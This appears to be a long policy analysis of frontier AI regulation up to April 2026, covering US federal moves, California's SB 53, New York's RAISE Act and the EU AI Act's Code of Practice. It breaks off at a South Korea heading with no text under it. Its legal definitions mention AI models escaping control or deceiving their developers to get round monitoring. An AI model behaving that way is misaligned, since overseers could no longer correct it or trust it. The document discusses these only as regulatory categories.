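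Supporters tried and failed again in the autumn with the annual defence authorisation bill, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least two failed attempts and says they included making some federal money conditional on a state not enforcing its AI laws. The administration soon tried that method without Congress.

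### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its action plan on 23 July 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. It wanted agencies to restrict AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but did not explain how to judge whether a law was prudent.

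In the passages on testing, by contrast, the administration acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. Agencies were to build secure places to test AI systems, develop better ways of measuring them, and meet researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. In time, regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI.

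The plan came surprisingly close to Anthropic's position on severe risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) highlights its statement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to work with frontier developers to evaluate those risks. Such tests could supply some of the facts that Ball had wanted policymakers to wait for.

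All of these recommendations were for federal agencies, however, so a developer could still refuse to let the government evaluate its model. CSIS thought the testing goals matched those of many state bills but found few concrete details about how the administration would carry them out.

### The December order and its deadlines

After the second failure in Congress, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't overturn a state law alone, so the order relied on lawsuits, money and the powers of federal agencies. The Federal Register (2025) has the text. On 24 April, six days before the eighteen months ended, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on the agencies' progress.

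| Task | Responsible | Due | Position in late April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | companies and states waiting to see which laws it would attack |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | missed |
| Make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | missed |
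| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | missed; promised "very soon" |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list of laws | clock not started |
| Draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state laws | White House advisers | no date | recommendations published 20 March |

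The broadband condition applied to "non-deployment" funds, meaning money left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws. The White House advisers' draft federal law was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI.

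Two provisions bear directly on what Anthropic had asked for. Commerce had to look for state laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and this could be a way to attack transparency laws. The FCC, by contrast, had to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard, which could have become the national transparency rule Anthropic wanted, depending on what was in it. But even if Commerce had published its list on time, the FCC would have had until 9 June 2026 just to open the proceeding.

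Axios wrote that the missed deadlines raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could act, but also that the assignments were hard because the agencies needed new policies that would survive in court. Meanwhile, White House officials phoned state legislators about individual bills, an approach Axios called "whack-a-mole". Platformer reported that officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety and transparency bills.

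### What the White House asked Congress for

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, is a four-page list of non-binding recommendations. It covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship, innovation, jobs and preemption of state laws. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the White House hoped to advance legislation within a few months.

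Only one of the White House's recommendations to Congress is about the dangers of frontier models. The White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what these models can do, and that they plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. It did not ask for safety frameworks, incident reports or tests before release, and it told Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI.

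It was more specific about the states, which it said should not be allowed to regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. They also should not be able to penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and control over zoning and their own purchases of AI.

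CSET reads the White House as wanting Congress to ban states from regulating AI development without regulating it federally, though one would expect federal regulation if the matter is too important for the states. Anthropic had also accepted preemption of state laws in October 2024, but as part of a federal law with safety duties, which the White House left out.

### The bills in Congress

The most demanding proposal came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violations would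 carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The department would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, to estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the people in charge of the model, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. It would also prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

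The ban on release is weak because a developer has to take part in the tests but, unlike under Amodei's 2023 proposal, doesn't have to pass them. A company could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report. The bill still went further than Anthropic's October post because it would have provided an independent check on developers. But it would not have required companies to publish anything, and the test reports would have gone to the developers.

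Some of the drafting was loose. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its operator asked for two. The department could probably have handled this sensibly, since the definition only affects what it tests for.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) saw the bill as a sign that members of both parties still wanted to address the biggest risks. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed the committee referral as the latest action.

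The main preemption draft with safety provisions was Blackburn's Trump America AI Act. She released the 291-page text for comment as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework. According to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, and Other Developments* (2026), it would require federal safety evaluations of advanced AI, make developers liable for defective products and repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and would leave stronger state protections for minors in place. CSET expected intense industry opposition to parts of the bill, particularly a duty of care for AI developers. Congress had not voted on it by 30 April.

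House Republican leaders unveiled two data privacy bills in the last full week of April and said they would take up AI next. Privacy was a discouraging precedent, because Congress had tried for years to pass a federal privacy law and repeatedly failed over whether it should override state laws. Axios expected Republicans to have difficulty fitting everything the White House wanted into one bill that Democrats would also support.

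### The case for restraint

The administration gave three main reasons for holding back, and the first was competition with China. Trump wrote in the December order that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. Vance made an economic version of the argument in Paris. In remarks published by VOA, he credited an open regulatory environment with drawing investment to the United States, and expected more than half of the estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 to go there. If American rules slow only American companies, developers elsewhere may still build dangerous models.

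This is a stronger objection to compulsory federal testing than to a duty to publish a safety framework, because testing could delay releases if the Department of Energy had too few qualified testers. The race with China is also a reason to require good security, since a developer loses its lead if it lets spies copy its model weights.

The second reason was cost. The December order describes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups, and adds that some states try to regulate beyond their borders. Supporters outside government agreed. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* called state AI laws "confusing, contradictory, and costly". The worry is reasonable given that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects. It is weaker for the few on frontier models, which CSIS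 found share most of their core duties and usually apply only above high thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue. The cost of a patchwork is also an argument for a single federal law, and Anthropic made that argument in 2024.

The third reason was doubt that the harms were real. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Casado had made a more careful version of this argument, which was defensible in February 2025 but much harder to defend on cyberattacks by the end of April 2026, after the espionage campaign and the British tests of Mythos. The administration had never denied the risks altogether, as its action plan shows. CSIS dates a marked rise in official concern to the release of Mythos in April, which was too late to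 produce any new rule before the eighteen months ended.

### Testing by agreement

On 30 April 2026, the federal government still had CAISI, which could test models before release under voluntary agreements with two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign similar agreements until May. By contrast, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 had applied to every company above its threshold.

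CAISI could not make a company submit a model, delay a release or fix what the testers found. If it discovered something alarming, it could only tell the developer and the rest of the government. Voluntary testing does have advantages. Evaluators can change their methods as models change, without waiting for a new rule, and developers may be more open with a body that can't punish them.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill, and there was little of it by the spring. The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 26 March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily blocked both measures, finding them likely unlawful. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI stayed in place through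 the dispute, though no statute would have stopped the company from ending it.

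## What had US states enacted by April 2026?

California and New York had each enacted a law on frontier models by 30 April 2026, but only California's was in force. Both are transparency laws, and neither requires a third-party audit.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with its author, Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted the next attempt to rest on evidence and convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025.

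A legislative analysis from July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), quotes the report at length. The experts asked legislators to concentrate on marginal risk. Casado had used the same test to argue against new rules, but the experts reached a different conclusion. They argued that developers know the most about what their models can do, and that the tobacco companies had shown the danger of letting an industry hide what it knows. Compulsory disclosure would give policymakers some of the evidence that Casado found lacking. The experts did not think disclosure was enough, because a company can disclose only what it has found out. They also recommended independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

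Wiener built many of these recommendations into SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January 2025. In July the committee added a yearly third-party audit of whether developers followed their own frameworks, reasoning that developers should not be the ones to judge their own compliance. The requirement would not begin until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The committee expected the law to create a market for auditors by then.

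By early September the bill no longer included the audit. The committee's September analysis lists this removal among many changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and several other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

| Provision | Drafts in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
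|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | over $100 million | over $500 million |
| Third-party audit | every year from 2030 | none |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | always reportable | reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Cyberattacks covered | any that a model carries out or assists | those without meaningful human oversight |
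| Risks from the company's own use of a model | published | confidential summary to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | protected | not protected |

Dropping the audit made no difference within the eighteen months, because the first one was more than three years away. The new definitions mattered sooner. In 2024 Anthropic had warned about people using models for cyberattacks, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved each stage, so a similar campaign would arguably fall outside the definition however much damage it did. A developer also does not have to report that spies have copied its model weights unless somebody is hurt as a result.

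### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

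SB 53 may cover very few developers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's database listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI). If that list were complete, the law would not apply to Anthropic, which had supported it. But these are outside estimates, and the true number may well be higher. SB 53 does not make developers disclose how much computing power they used, so the public can't easily check who is covered.

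A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

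"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition applies Casado's concept of marginal risk by excluding help that consists only of information already available elsewhere in a similar form.

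Developers must publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

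All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers thefts of model weights that hurt someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents too.

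Employees who work on these risks may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law, and the company must not retaliate. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections cover a narrow group, so an engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

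Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million, and only against a large developer. The penalty applies to failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about the risks or the framework, and failing to follow the framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

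SB 53 does little to address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and places most of its duties on companies with high revenues. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk, which could require another law.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

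New York's legislature began with a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which the state senate passed on 12 June 2025. Its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes (2025), compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that these criteria would probably have included Safe Superintelligence, a company thought to be doing large training runs with no revenue.

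The bill also set a loose standard. A framework had to describe protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and a developer could not release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Two people who had seen Governor Kathy Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that she proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's wording (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). She signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

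The New York State Senate's amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one that copies most of SB 53's definitions and publication duties. The new article drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement that protections be appropriate. According to CSIS, the first version of the bill also included audits and whistleblower protection, neither of which is in the final law.

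New York did add some things of its own:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary incident report | within 15 days of discovery | within 72 hours of knowing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has happened |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
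| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | for staff who handle severe risks | none in the act |
| Registration | none | a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |

The new office is probably the most useful addition. Large developers pay for it, and it can make rules that require further reports. It will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, which would settle some of the uncertainty about who is covered. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is less important than it looks, because the definition of an incident is as narrow as California's and a developer could go for years without having one to report.

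The amendment also delayed the start date. The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, in March 2026, which was within Anthropic's eighteen months. The new date is eight months after the eighteen months ended, so New York's law had been enacted but was not yet in force on 30 April 2026.

### A release on 30 April 2026

Suppose that a company with $2 billion of revenue in 2025 trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in both states on 30 April 2026. That day, SB 53 obliges the company to

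- have a framework on its website that covers all ten subjects, and be following it;
- publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, with a way to contact the company;
- publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, of how far outside evaluators took part, and of anything else it did under the framework;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its compliance.

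The company can put all the required information about the model in the system card it would probably have published anyway. It does not have to ask the state for permission or send it the test results. New York's RAISE Act requires nothing that day. For a release on or after 1 January 2027, it would require nearly the same publications, and the company would also need to have a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the office's costs.

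If the company discovered a critical safety incident on the day of release, its report to California would be due by 15 May, whereas New York's rule would have required one by 3 May.

SB 53 does not assign anyone to check developers' frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services is required to review developers' incident reports, but not their frameworks or transparency reports. The attorney general can sue if a document is missing or false, and will probably depend on employees, journalists and rival companies to notice. New York's office will implement that state's law and could make developers submit their frameworks, but the act does not require it to assess their quality.

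A company could instead publish a weak framework and do everything it describes. The framework might say that two employees will spend an afternoon asking the model for help with a biological weapon, that the company will add a filter if they find the answers alarming, and that it uses no outside evaluators. It might cover the other subjects just as thinly. The company would still very likely comply with either law. According to the California committee's analyses, the bill does not prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage the risks. Critics could embarrass the company, and after a disaster its victims might cite the document in a lawsuit under other laws, but the attorney general would have no clear ground for a penalty.

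A more careful company could be worse off. If it promised two weeks of testing by outside biologists and stopped after one, it would have broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, even though it had tested far more than the first company. This gives developers a reason to promise less than they intend to do. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it would have treated the two companies more sensibly, because the first company's framework could itself have been challenged for its weak protections.

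### The laws and the October 2024 post

Anthropic's first element was transparency, and both laws provide most of what it asked for. Developers must publish their thresholds and safeguards, and a summary of the risk evaluation for each new model. Anthropic also wanted some way to verify these statements. The laws prohibit false statements, and California protects the employees most likely to spot them. These measures are much weaker than an audit, but the ban imposes the duty of honesty that Anthropic had liked most in SB 1047.

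California and New York adopted only one of Anthropic's suggestions on incentives, which was to list the threats that a framework must address. They do this through their definition of catastrophic risk. The result is close to a rule that requires only disclosure, which Anthropic had warned about in its post.

Both states did well on simplicity and focus. Their laws are limited to severe risks, spare small companies and accept existing system cards. They also let a state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own, if one is adopted and is at least as strict. The exception is New York's disclosure statement, in which a privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This requirement does not obviously reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

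SB 53 is therefore a binding law that fully meets only one of the three criteria. It makes developers publish their frameworks, but it only partly lets anyone check them and does little to reward good ones.

### How much do the laws change?

The laws mostly codify what developers already did. The best evidence is in the legislators' own findings in both statutes, which state that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an "industry best practice". CSIS compared state bills and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the most demanding ones failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that already had a framework and published system cards would have had to change little in January 2026.

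The 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A law that only requires companies to describe what they do will not make the other four do such testing.

The first argument for the laws is that developers above the thresholds will have to admit it if they don't test. Legislators in both states found that not all developers were publishing consistent and sufficient information, and Amodei had made much the same complaint about voluntary frameworks. Before 2026, developers could publish nothing, or quietly drop a promise they had published. SB 53 requires them to publish, and to explain such a change within 30 days. California also gets regular information about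 models that a company uses internally and has not released, which system cards don't have to include.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters call the law a critical first step and that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. The law's modesty has practical advantages. The state senate passed SB 53 37–0 and the governor signed it, whereas SB 1047, which would have done more, never became law. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must also recommend any needed changes to SB 53's thresholds each year.

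SB 53 is a good first step if further laws build on it, but New York is a discouraging example. Hochul used SB 53 as a model to weaken a bill that went further, so California's law acted as a ceiling. Still, a duty to publish is better than the voluntary system it replaced, and it places very little burden on careful companies. Its benefit depends mostly on how many careless developers are large enough to be covered, and in April 2026 the public had no reliable list of covered developers.

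### Enforcement and pending bills

A lawsuit by California's attorney general would be the clearest public sign of enforcement. Incident reports, employees' reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. During the law's first four months, outsiders could judge compliance mainly from what developers chose to publish about themselves.

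Several other states were still considering frontier bills when the eighteen months ended on 30 April 2026. CSIS compares three of them, including Massachusetts S. 2630 and Illinois SB 315. The Massachusetts bill closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds and reporting times, and would let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. The Illinois bill would require outside evaluations.

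Michigan's HB 4668 would also make evaluations compulsory, and comes closest to meeting Newsom's old objection about smaller models. It would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in computing power if its developer had spent at least $100 million on models over the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks this is aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million but built on much more expensive work. But the bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS did not consider it close to approval, and thought legislators might remove both the compulsory evaluations and the lower threshold before passing it.

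## What had governments outside the United States enacted by April 2026?

On 30 April 2026 the European Union and South Korea had binding safety duties for frontier models in force, but neither was yet fining developers who ignored them. Japan's new law imposed almost no duties, and China's binding rules dealt mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public. The British government had promised a law on frontier models but had not introduced a bill.

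| | Main rule | Adopted | Binding? | Enforceable on 30 April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024, before the eighteen months | yes | not until 2 August 2026 |
| European Union | Code of Practice | July 2025, during | no, companies choose to sign | no |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | December 2024, during | yes | weakly; no fines for at least the first year |
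| Japan | AI promotion act | May 2025, during | barely | no penalties |
| China | Generative AI measures | July 2023, before | yes, mainly on content | yes |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025, during | no | no |
| United Kingdom | none | bill promised in July 2024 | no | no |

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU adopted the AI Act four months before Anthropic's October 2024 post, so the law can't have been a response to the warning. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, nine months into the eighteen-month period.

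Under the European Commission's guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce language, or make images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The duties, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, are to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

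The relevant duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. In May 2026, using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power largely answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047, which California's later law did not answer.

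A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not really among the most capable, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces these duties, which are to

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
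- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Developers had until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had put on the market before 2 August 2025. On 30 April 2026, the EU rules therefore applied to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but not yet to Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. The rules cover only models placed on the European market. The Commission counts internal use as well if it is essential to a product or service for other people, but a developer that keeps a model in its own laboratory for research may have no obligations under the rules. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

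### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify which dangers a developer must test for, or how much risk is too much. Independent experts appointed by the Commission worked out the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. A company that follows it before releasing a new model takes roughly these steps:

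1. It writes a safety framework and settles it at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It lists the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
3. It tests the model for each risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
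4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. If the risks are acceptable by that standard, it may release the model. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.
6. By the day of release it sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves what the model did.

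The AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company sends the main justification straight away. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months.

The company in the last section that complied with California's law by promising a single afternoon of biological testing would have much more trouble complying with the Code. Its tests would not be state of the art, and it would have to explain to a regulator why the results made the risk acceptable. The Code therefore does more than SB 53 to discourage weak frameworks. Its main weakness is that the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. A developer that sets its risk tiers too high can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office challenges its reasoning.

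The Code also requires developers to secure their models, at minimum, against disloyal insiders and against thieves comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report one that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a grave breach of cybersecurity, ten if somebody has died, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers cyberattacks whether or not a person was directing the model. An operation like the 2025 espionage campaign would therefore probably be reportable to the AI Office, though California's law would arguably not cover it.

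The Code's publication requirements are weaker than SB 53's and further from what Anthropic proposed. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". However, the EU gives a regulator much more information than California does, and it came closer to Anthropic's proposal on verification.

### Who signed, and who objected

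*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 28 signatories in mid-April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies that do not train frontier models. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation and excessive on copyright. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

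Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and find another way to show the Commission that it does. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden.

Kaplan's complaint has some basis when it comes to outside testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models but does not say who should do it. The Code requires independent evaluators, except when the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find qualified people. CSIS reports that industry attacked this as an addition to the law, while Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". Both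 sides have a point, because legislators left the question open, but a regulator that sees only a company's own tests can't easily tell whether the company tried hard. Since the Code is voluntary, Meta could have proposed another way to make its tests credible.

Other companies objected to the timetable. About fifty members of the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the rest of the Act, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models still began on schedule. The companies' complaint was reasonable, because the Code came out only 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. But the Commission had set a later date to begin enforcing them, and the largest developers already had safety frameworks. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared these frameworks with the Code and found that they had much in common.

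Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the guidance by saying that legal certainty helps companies "innovate with confidence" while keeping their models safe, according to EUbusiness. The argument is sound for a company that knows it is covered, but coverage was uncertain. In May 2026 the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* still described the threshold of 10²⁵ as under review.

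The experts who drafted the safety chapter feared that the threshold would soon catch hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests of capability or make it easier for companies to challenge their status. Their concern is sensible, because a small regulator that must read hundreds of reports will read each one badly. They also wanted a team to follow technical developments, which was "nobody's job" at the time, better protection for whistleblowers, and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

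The EU law is less strict in some respects than its reputation suggests. According to CSIS, even legislators who wanted strict rules never considered a compulsory shutdown mechanism or duties for companies that rent out computing power, both of which were in California's SB 1047. Experts told CSIS that European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. But the EU law covers more models and more types of harm than any of the American state laws, and unlike SB 1047, it was in force.

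### A year of duties without sanctions

When the eighteen months ended, the Commission could not yet punish a developer that broke these rules. Its powers over general-purpose models began 94 days later, on 2 August 2026, and allowed it to demand documents, get access to models to test them, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

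Until August the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", a term from the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It received notifications and other information from developers and discussed with them how they could assess risks better. The Commission also promised that during the first year the AI Office would be lenient with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice, treating them as acting in good faith.

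A legal duty is still useful before sanctions begin if everyone knows when they will start. A developer that released a model in autumn 2025 and planned to keep selling it had good reason to prepare the paperwork. The dialogues also gave European officials regular contact with developers under a legal duty, which American officials had lost when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. But a careless company ran no risk of a fine in April 2026, and outsiders had little way of identifying such a company because the law keeps what companies submit confidential. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers had signed the Code and were implementing it, but nobody outside the AI Office could properly check that.

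### South Korea

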